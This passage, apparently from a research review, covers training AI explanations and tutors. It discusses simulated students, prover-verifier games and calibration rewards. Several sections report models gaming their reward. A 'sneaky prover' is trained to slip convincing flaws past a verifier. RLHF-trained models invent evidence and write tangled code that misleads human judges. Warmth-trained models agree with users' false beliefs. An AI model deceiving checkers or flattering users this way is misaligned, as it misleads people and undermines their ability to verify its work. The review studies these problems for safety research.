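A developer could narrow the gap by building the simulated student from real learners' records. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 30 chess players. The simulators predicted the player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when instructed to imitate the player. The researchers then used such a simulator to reward a chess tutor. Human experts rated this tutor more accurate and more personal than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. However, the study did not measure whether the tutor's advice improved anyone's chess.

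### Trials with human learners

Trials with people have mostly tested other kinds of tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. It tested LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with human tutors supervising its messages. Students who worked with LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% of those who had human tutors alone. The trial was small and exploratory, and the supervision makes it hard to tell how much the model contributed to the result.

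Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had also tested a version of LearnLM with a simulated student, and it raised the student's solve rate by only 4.3 points. The versions may differ, but a poor result with a simulated student evidently doesn't mean that people will learn little.

The largest trial used general-purpose models with brief instructions and no special training. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor or an hour of unrelated videos, between two tests modeled on the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or fewer than two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutoring raised scores by 0.6 points more than AI tutoring, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent overall, though not on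 the verbal section alone. No group only practiced GRE questions, so part of the gain may have come from practice rather than the tutors' explanations.

Expert tutors in the same project also compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems. Some models that did badly in these comparisons still produced learning gains similar to those of human tutors, which weakens the case for judging a tutor by expert ratings, including those given to the chess tutor. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies helped, because in the mathematics sessions students sent more messages to faster models and then completed more practice problems correctly.

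Northcutt and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' performance in math practice but lowered their scores once the help was removed. A reward based on how students perform with the tutor available could favor this kind of help.

One reinforcement-learning system has improved results in a school, but it chose exercises instead of writing explanations. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusted the difficulty of practice problems over five months in a high school. Students who used the system did better on an unaided final exam than students who received the problems in a fixed order.

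Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Only ten measured what people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. No known trial has compared people taught by a model before it was trained on a student's later success with people taught by the same model afterward.

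## Rewarding answers that can be checked: prover-verifier games

A student model that does well after reading a correct explanation might have accepted a wrong one just as readily. To reward checkability, training also has to show the student wrong answers and favor explanations that help it distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried rewarding checkable solutions to school mathematics problems. They adapted a game that other researchers had proposed three years earlier. They call their goal legibility, but their tests measured checkability, meaning whether readers could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

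### The provers and the verifier

One large model from the GPT-4 family plays two roles. As the helpful prover, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it has instructions to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and it should make the wrong solution convincing. The verifier, a much smaller model pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, scores each solution without seeing the correct answer.

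The ideal result has two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could write. Language models can't fully achieve either, so the training only tries to get closer to both.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives this math problem as an example. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is Shawna's father?

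- **The helpful prover** works out that Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9 and her father is 5 × 9 = 45.
- **The sneaky prover, in the first round,** also finds that Shawna is 9, but then writes that 5 × 9 = 36.
- **The sneaky prover, in the third round,** writes that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first uses the father's number instead of Shawna's, so a reader has to go back to the question to notice the mistake.

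The verifier learns from pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, much as an RLHF reward model learns from people's choices. It learns to score the solution ending in 45 above the one ending in 75.

The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the problem and this one. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the answer suits the role and −V′ when it doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. With invented scores, four solutions would earn:

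| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, clear | 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 75, correct multiplication | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 45, garbled | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 36, obvious slip | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the garbled right answer earns less than the fairly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues designed the reward this way because the game worked better when being convincing counted for more than giving the right or wrong answer the role called for.

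Training repeats these steps:

1. The verifier trains on solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. The prover trains in both roles, on problems that the verifier hasn't seen.
3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Solutions from both roles then join the verifier's training data.

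Both models start each round from their original state, so only the data carries over. A trick such as 3 × 5 may fool one verifier, but the next one is trained on examples of it. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find a trick that worked.

When the verifier used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, it was too weak and the solutions degenerated. In a rambling answer to the question about Shawna's father, the prover wrote about "useful naming conventions" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover solved problems well but explained them poorly. This supports Kernion's concern about models that learn to write for capable model readers, but Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that different training settings would have helped.

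### Rewarding a reader's doubts

If a user gives every answer a thumbs-up, even bad explanations get the highest possible rating. In the prover-verifier game, a verifier that gave every solution the same score would do no better than chance at its own task. V′ would always be zero, so the prover would get a reward of −1 for every solution and learn nothing from the verifier's approval.

This is the main difference between training for checkability and training for a pleasant or even successful conversation. A user may be satisfied with the reply that the father's age "follows from the two ratios" and is 45. But a verifier given both that reply and the same sentence with 75 in place of 45 would have no basis for scoring either one higher.

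Kirchner and colleagues also removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. This resembles the earlier proposal to reward persuasion on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. The prover learned to exploit the smaller verifiers, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining a verifier on the resulting mistakes generally delayed this, and some of the larger verifiers eventually withstood 8,000 training steps. But a pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions.

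A correctness gate gave the helpful prover the verifier's score for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. In the table, the garbled solution with the right answer, 45, would earn 0, and the convincing one with the wrong answer, 75, would earn −2. That ordering seems better, but the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognize the sneaky prover's style without checking the mathematics. A very small model could indeed tell the provers apart throughout this training. With the original reward, it could do so only in the early rounds. The gate may not be the cause, since the shortcut exists only because the verifier learns from a sneaky prover that is nearly always wrong.

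In these games, the verifier reads one solution and scores it. Kirchner and colleagues expect that letting the verifier ask questions would make learning more efficient. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) generalizes the game to several forms of interaction and tests them on a toy graph problem and on checking code with language models.

But not every question tests an answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyze a person questioning a model about a claim, and count a reply as evidence only if the question had a known chance of exposing a false claim. Asking "What does 'five times as old' mean?" may help the reader, but the reply isn't evidence that 75 is right or wrong. Asking "Which sentence gives the 5 in 3 × 5?" does test the answer, because no sentence gives that 5.

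One of their examples is a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and fails one, checking a random requirement exposes the conflict 5% of the time. After ten independent checks, the bad schedule still has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of passing. A standard randomized test of a matrix multiplication is far more powerful. It catches a wrong result at least half the time, so five independent tests leave at most about a 3% chance of missing it.

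More checks also give a correct claim more chances to fail, because people make mistakes and models sometimes answer badly. If a correct claim passes each check 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of passing ten in a row. Zhang and colleagues work out how many checks keep both kinds of error acceptably low. Their guarantees assume that someone can put a limit on how often each check fails, which is difficult for an ordinary explanation. In simulations where a second model did the checking, it rejected most of the deliberately wrong defenses. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest only for some tasks and pairs of models.

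### Judging a solution in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. The contractors had at most 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover after different rounds, and from a version trained only to get the right answer. Each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions from each source. The analysis used 15,983 judgments and left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

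The contractors could reliably judge the starting model's solutions, which resembled the human-written mathematics in its training. As training for correctness alone improved the model, they became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. The decline was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where people most need to catch its mistakes.

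This experiment is the best evidence that rewarding only correct answers can make explanations harder for people to check. It compared people's judgments of solutions from the same model at different stages of training, whereas Clark and colleagues counted features of the text. The 45-second time limit may have exaggerated the effect, because the solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and a long solution is harder to check in that time even if every sentence is clear. But late in training, many solutions were also largely unintelligible.

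The helpful prover did much better. Its solutions became easier for people to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the starting model's solutions, even though the prover solved many more problems. So training with a small model as the reader helped human readers, at least on short arithmetic problems with familiar solutions.

The sneaky prover's mistakes also seemed to become harder for people to spot, though the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline in their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that such a prover could help train models to find errors. But it has also been trained to write persuasive falsehoods, and it shares all its parameters with the helpful prover.

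### The size of the legibility tax

The prover trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the grade-school test problems, while the version trained only for correctness solved about 80%. This 20-point gap is the legibility tax. Both versions started as the same model, and a program checked their final answers. The figures come from *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a 2026 follow-up by Kim and Lee at KAIST in South Korea. OpenAI reported that its method achieved half the improvement that training only for correctness did, which would put the starting model at around 40%.

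Kirchner and colleagues took the idea of a tax from Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which describes three taxes on a safer model: lost performance, the cost of developing it, and the delay in deploying it. The legibility tax is a loss of performance, but the game also has a development cost because it trains two models over several rounds.

Several features of the experiment could have increased the tax:

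- The prover had to do its reasoning in the same text that the verifier judged. Kirchner and colleagues say that this may make their estimate too pessimistic.
- The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same model was learning to write wrong answers in its other role.
- The reward penalized correct solutions that the verifier found less convincing than average, as with the garbled 45 in the table.

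The size of the tax also depends on which versions of the model a developer compares. Stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have produced a less accurate model with clearer solutions, and so a smaller tax. Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

The 20-point figure is a 2024 result on problems that are now easy for models. An open model with 7 billion parameters now solves about 89% of a standard set of grade-school problems without further training. No known study has repeated the human test with a current frontier model, so the tax on such a model could be much smaller on these problems. Nobody has measured the tax on research mathematics or long programming tasks.

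### Rewriting a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve problems and another explain the solutions. Kim and Lee tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as the solver and another copy of it as the translator. The solver's training ends before the game starts. The translator plays both the helpful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and the sneaky role, in which it must argue for a wrong one. The verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

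| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy fell by one problem out of 1,024. This success was predictable, because a translator that copies the answer can't lower accuracy by much, and Sullivan and Koller's theorems don't rule it out. The 35-point drop in accuracy in the ordinary game is a less reliable result, because Kim and Lee changed several details of OpenAI's method. They note that their version's lack of a separate chain of thought could have caused much of the drop.

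So a translator can avoid the loss of accuracy, but rewriting introduces new risks. Kim and Lee call a rewrite faithful if its answer matches the solver's. They also instruct the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer and the verifier's score. The translator could therefore replace the solver's argument with a different one that the verifier scores higher.

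A more basic problem, shown in one of the published examples, is that the helpful translator can leave out the step that shows which answer is right. The question asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver works out that today's figure is 126 and that 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the helpful translator gives the 42 and the 126 but omits the addition and just states the answer as 168. The sneaky translator gives the same two numbers and states the answer as 126. Kim and Lee describe the later rewrites as shorter and more structured, but this one is less useful to a reader who wants to check the answer.

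The translator also inherits the solver's mistakes, like the Sakana teacher that starts from a given solution. When the solver is wrong, the reward discourages the translator from being very convincing, but gives it no reason to reveal or correct the error:

| Rewrite of a wrong solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Repeats the answer, more convincing than average | Minus its normalized score |
| Repeats the answer, average or less convincing | −2 |
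| Corrects the answer | −2 |

The translator writes four versions of each solution, so the highest possible normalized score is about 1.7. Any version that repeats the mistake and is more convincing than average therefore earns more than one that corrects it. The best strategy is to repeat the mistake and be only slightly more convincing than average. This matters because the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. A developer could let the translator reject solutions it can't justify, but some questions would then go unanswered.

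*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) makes that choice. One model solves a problem, and another rewrites the solution as a series of small changes to a list of established facts. Each change must be justified by a cited result, a computation or a statement in the problem. Separate model judges then check whether the justification covers everything that changed. For example, if a step divides by a quantity, an earlier step must have shown that the quantity isn't zero. The rewriting model can reject a solution when it finds a false fact or an unjustified step.

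On 185 expert-level questions, *Theoria* certified 105 answers, 96 of them correct. The solver's accuracy doesn't drop, but 80 questions have no certified answer, and nine wrong answers come with a step-by-step justification that passed every check. Model judges that read whole solutions were about as precise when they accepted a similar number of answers, but they made mistakes on different problems.

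The rewriting was more useful for finding particular kinds of error. Saldivar and Slivinski planted mistakes in 95 proofs. The step-by-step judges caught 90 of them, while a judge reading the whole proof caught 79. Most of the improvement came from catching hidden assumptions, where the detection rate rose from 62.5% to 90.6%. The detection rate for arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems did not change, as they had predicted, because those mistakes are already visible in ordinary prose.

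Some errors can survive the rewriting. If the rewriting model reads "at most" as "at least", every later step may be valid for the wrong problem. A word's meaning can also shift gradually over several steps, none of which looks wrong. *Theoria* checks the initial facts against the question, but Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that subtle misreadings can get through, as they can when people translate a problem into a formal proof language. A person who relies on the rewritten version still has to compare it with the original question.

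### Reasoning that a weaker model can finish

A less adversarial approach rewards a model for reasoning that another model can use. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% through and had a 3-billion-parameter model try to finish it. The larger model earned one reward for its own correct answer and another, with ten times the weight, if the smaller model also got the answer right.

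| Test | Correctness only | With reward for usable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% |

Accuracy rose slightly on all four tests, so reasoning can be made useful to a weaker reader without losing accuracy. But usefulness is an easier requirement to meet than checkability. The smaller model never has to reject a wrong answer, and reasoning that states the right answer early would help it without explaining anything. Lee and colleagues tested whether the model's answers became more accurate and consistent, but didn't test whether they became easier to check.

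In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models partial chains of thought from 12 open reasoning models and measured how often the small models reached the right answer, averaged over different cutoff points. On competition mathematics, the reasoning models that more often led small models to the right answer also wrote reasoning that weak models could check more accurately. On graduate-level science, this relationship disappeared after the researchers accounted for length, probably because a weak model can't check a fact it doesn't know.

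The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for usefulness to weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third for usefulness, but their reasoning was much longer and more repetitive. So there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and usefulness, and the correlation across models was only −0.39. The models also differ in many other ways, and Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers.

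They also scored the reasoning with three reward models. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores barely correlated with how much the reasoning helped a weaker model, so training against reward models like these would probably not make reasoning easier to check.

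## When clearer answers make errors harder to notice

People are often more likely to believe an explanation when it is easy to follow. This does no harm when the answer is right, but a clear argument for a wrong answer may persuade a reader who would have doubted a muddled one. In two prominent experiments, researchers trained models to win people's approval or to sound friendly, and reported that the models' errors became more convincing or more common. Neither experiment tested clarity itself, so the results apply only partly to clearer explanations.

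### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used two tasks and two models of about 7 billion parameters each, small even for 2024.

- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. It trained against one of two reward models. One predicted people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other predicted the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena.
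- **Programming.** The model wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed the two simplest tests for that problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of only 2.4 simple tests, so this reward imitated a human judge.

People then judged whether the models' answers were correct, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

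| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than random guessing. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the mistakes were. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

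In the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After RLHF, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One wrong answer about open-access journals included economic statistics, which a judge cited as a reason to agree.

The programs misled people in nearly the opposite way, by being harder to read. After RLHF, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges gave up on reading them and relied on tests. One such program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The model learned to produce whatever won approval, which was coherence in one task and unreadable code in the other, so the study doesn't show that clarity misleads people.

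Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone. Accuracy improved, and people accepted wrong answers much less often than they did after RLHF. But in the reading task the explanations were generally unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure.

### A judge that never read the passage

The study's claim to represent ordinary RLHF has since come into doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that both reward models were trained on only the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, without the passage. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of the passage, though the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to determine the answer.

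The policy could rarely identify the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the surest way to get a higher reward was to argue more plausibly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time and made up evidence for it.

They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but brought back the missing and shortened passages, the model did little better than chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

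Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. The corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether those mistakes became more convincing. In the programming task, the training program cut off about a third of the problems and limited answers to 384 tokens. They suspect that this limit encouraged denser code, much as a length penalty made a small model drop optional words in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

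Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real judges often can't check everything either. The original paper doesn't mention the limits, and they are a poor guide to how a careful developer would run RLHF. But users who give conversational feedback face similar limits. Someone who asks a chatbot what a contract says without having read it can rate the reply only by how it sounds. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading models. They doubt only that this experiment reveals much about training on the judgments of paid annotators.

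The corrected run also suggests giving the listener the source as a remedy, because the policy can then often earn more reward by being right than by being plausible. This works for contracts and passages, but many questions come with no document that would settle them.

### Training models to sound warm

Approval of an answer depends on many qualities, including accuracy, confidence and tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tried to change only the tone. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly while preserving their meaning and facts. They then trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

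The warm models' error rates rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, about 5 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates were between 4% and 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects them, but the warm model agrees.

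Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. So if a developer's correctness gate covers only mathematics problems, the model could become less truthful about medicine without losing any reward.

#### The models trained to sound cold

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers tested whether warmth caused the additional errors. They had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which they describe as direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained some of the models on those. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, and were consistently lower than those of the warm models.

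This means that fine-tuning on these conversations wasn't enough by itself to cause the errors, and neither was just any change in style. Reply length doesn't explain them either. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but after adjusting for length, the researchers still found an increase of 7.0 points.

The control can't show which part of the warm style reduced accuracy. The final version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), acknowledges that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, and it adds GPT-4o to the two models in the original control. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions tested, compared with about 90% in the earlier version. The new title also includes the qualifier "can".

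It is hard to change one quality of a text without changing others. For example, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that its most persuasive explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

#### Warmth and clarity

Ibrahim and colleagues count empathy, informal language and validation as signs of warmth. People who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and a model that learns from their writing may pick up both habits. Clarity doesn't conflict with correcting people in this way. An explanation of why 7^100 ends in 1 contradicts a user who believes it ends in 7, whether or not the explanation is clear.

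If anything, the cold style is closer to what a reward for clarity would favor, because it was direct and concise. Training models to use it reduced their accuracy little or not at all. The comparison is imperfect because a concise reply can also be too dense to follow. The models also learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done to earn a reward.

The results matter more when the reward measures overall conversational quality. People's reactions reflect warmth as well as clarity, as Meta found when training on heart emojis made its chatbot more cheerful, and as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update. A developer who wants only clarity could measure warmth separately and check that it isn't rising along with the reward. Testing the model on users who are sad or mistaken would also help, because the plain questions in most tests would understate the problem.

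### How readers respond

A friendly style can mislead people even when the facts in a reply stay the same. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 participants they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it a question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style.

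People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry doesn't give the size of the effect. Because all the replies were false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also makes people trust true information more. If it raises trust in true and false information equally, people are no worse at telling them apart, but they will still act on more false advice.

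Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others saw a button for checking the evidence, which they either had to press before continuing or could ignore. The icon didn't reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button pressed it anyway. They may have been more skeptical from the start, but that can't explain the lower trust among people who had to press it.

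Readers can become more careful when prompted to check, but a developer can't assume they will check unprompted. If people like those in the experiment supplied the reward, a model would receive more reward for a falsehood written conversationally than for the same falsehood stated plainly.

#### When an explanation helps people catch mistakes

Explanations can have a similar effect. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested people on tasks where they and an AI system were about equally accurate, and found that explanations made people rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong.

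Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect depended on the task. They gave people an AI model's answers to visual puzzles, in which a person chooses the shape that completes a pattern, and to logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some answers came with further help, such as an explanation or the probability that the model assigned to its answer.

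On the visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than they were with the answer alone. In a comparison between groups, people who saw explanations were the least likely to override the model's mistakes. People who saw probabilities were the most accurate, but no form of help was significantly better than the answer alone.

For the logic problems, the explanations that people found clearest were also the most useful. People rated the language model's explanations clearer than those written by experts. The model's explanations also led to higher accuracy than the answer alone, the probabilities or the experts' explanations, and helped more people reject the model's wrong answers. The model was right 60% of the time, and only the people who read its explanations did better than that.

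Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle forces people to translate words back into shapes, which takes up working memory. A logic problem and its explanation are both text, so a reader can check each step against the problem. This fits the evidence from training for checkability, in which good explanations make mistakes easier to find.

The paper dates from April 2026, and Cohen and colleagues had revised it twice by November. In the current abstract, they conclude only that different tasks need different kinds of help. In the conclusion, they still warn more broadly of a "Persuasion Paradox", in which explanations raise people's confidence and reliance without improving their decisions, and sometimes make the decisions worse. The logic results support only a weaker version of this claim, because even with the best explanations people were better at accepting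 right answers than at rejecting wrong ones.

The probabilities were of little use for the logic problems because the model gave most of its answers a probability near 1, whether they were right or wrong. They followed its accuracy more closely on the visual puzzles, where the best results came from accepting the model's answer when its probability was high and leaving the other puzzles to people. A developer who wants readers to know when to doubt an answer therefore has to make the model's confidence match its accuracy.

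### Rewarding a listener's correct judgments

The main reply to these worries is that a developer doesn't have to reward a model simply for convincing people. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, rewarded a model when a listener accepted its right answers and rejected its wrong ones. A wrong answer then does better if it sounds doubtful. They prepared the training data in four steps:

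1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, writes ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions and expresses its confidence in each.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one, then removes the answer from the reply.
3. A second copy of Mistral-7B plays the listener. It reads what is left and estimates the probability that it would accept the answer. Anything above 0.66, the median in the training data, counts as acceptance.
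4. The program pairs better and worse replies to the same question, which gives about 14,000 pairs for DPO training.

The listener has instructions to ignore what it knows about the subject, but models find this difficult, which is why the program removes the answer. The listener has to judge the reply by how confident it sounds. The replies rank as follows:

| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
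|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Best | Middle |
| Wrong answer | Worst | Best |

Suppose the model is unsure of the last digit of 7^100 and incorrectly writes that it is definitely 7. If the listener accepts this, the reply ranks last. The reply "It might be 7, but I'm guessing" gives the same wrong answer, but it ranks first if the listener rejects that answer. A correctness gate would give both replies zero.

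#### Results with people

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the method with five people recruited online, who accepted or rejected answers the model gave to 100 trivia questions before and after training. The results exclude questions the participants could already answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
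| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

After the model's training, people accepted 47% fewer of its wrong answers and almost as many of its right ones as before. They made the correct decision 69% of the time, up from 52%. This is encouraging because the model had trained only with a simulated listener. But the 2024 test was very small, and it used a base model without the usual training for conversation.

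The model also learned to say that it didn't know, although no training example showed this. With the simulated listener, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 0.8% to 25%. This caution was mostly justified, since the original model had been much less accurate on those questions, but the trained model also declined some that the original had answered correctly. For example, the model correctly named "Upside Down" as a number one single from Diana Ross's album *Diana* before training, but afterwards said it wasn't familiar with her work.

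The chat version of Llama-3-70B, a larger model that had already been through conversational training, changed less. Of the answers the simulated listener accepted, 79% were right, up from 76%, but the listener accepted 87% of the right answers, down from 98%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to believe a mistake than to ignore a correct answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose their ranking on the assumption that believing a mistake is worse, and they note that this assumption won't suit every use.

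#### Confidence without reasons

LACIE makes a model's tone more informative, but it doesn't make explanations easier to check. The listener can't test whether the reasons support the answer, because the answer is missing. After training, the model gave December as the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, with 100% confidence and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A reader would rightly accept this answer but would learn nothing about why it is correct. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people may find such replies annoying.

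The method also relies on the model's confidence being at least somewhat lower when it is wrong. If its confidence in a wrong answer is high, it will use the same authoritative tone as for a correct one, and readers who have learned to trust that tone will be easier to mislead.

The ranking also places a rejected wrong answer as high as an accepted right one, so a model could in principle do well by giving wrong answers and sounding doubtful about them. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the trained models were about as accurate as before on the questions they answered. Later methods fix this flaw by rewarding correctness separately.

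### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Ordinary verifiable-reward training doesn't encourage calibration. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that such training gives a model a reason to guess when it is uncertain.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *p* between 0 and 1, and receives

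R = c − (p − c)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. It penalizes both confident mistakes and needless doubt about right answers.

For a question that the model has a 60% chance of getting right, the possible rewards include these:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
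|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

A plain right-or-wrong reward would average 0.6 for a model that is right 60% of the time, whatever confidence it stated. Under the confidence-based reward, a model with probability *a* of being right does best by stating *a*, which gives an average reward of *a*². This average increases with *a*, so the model still gains by finding better answers.

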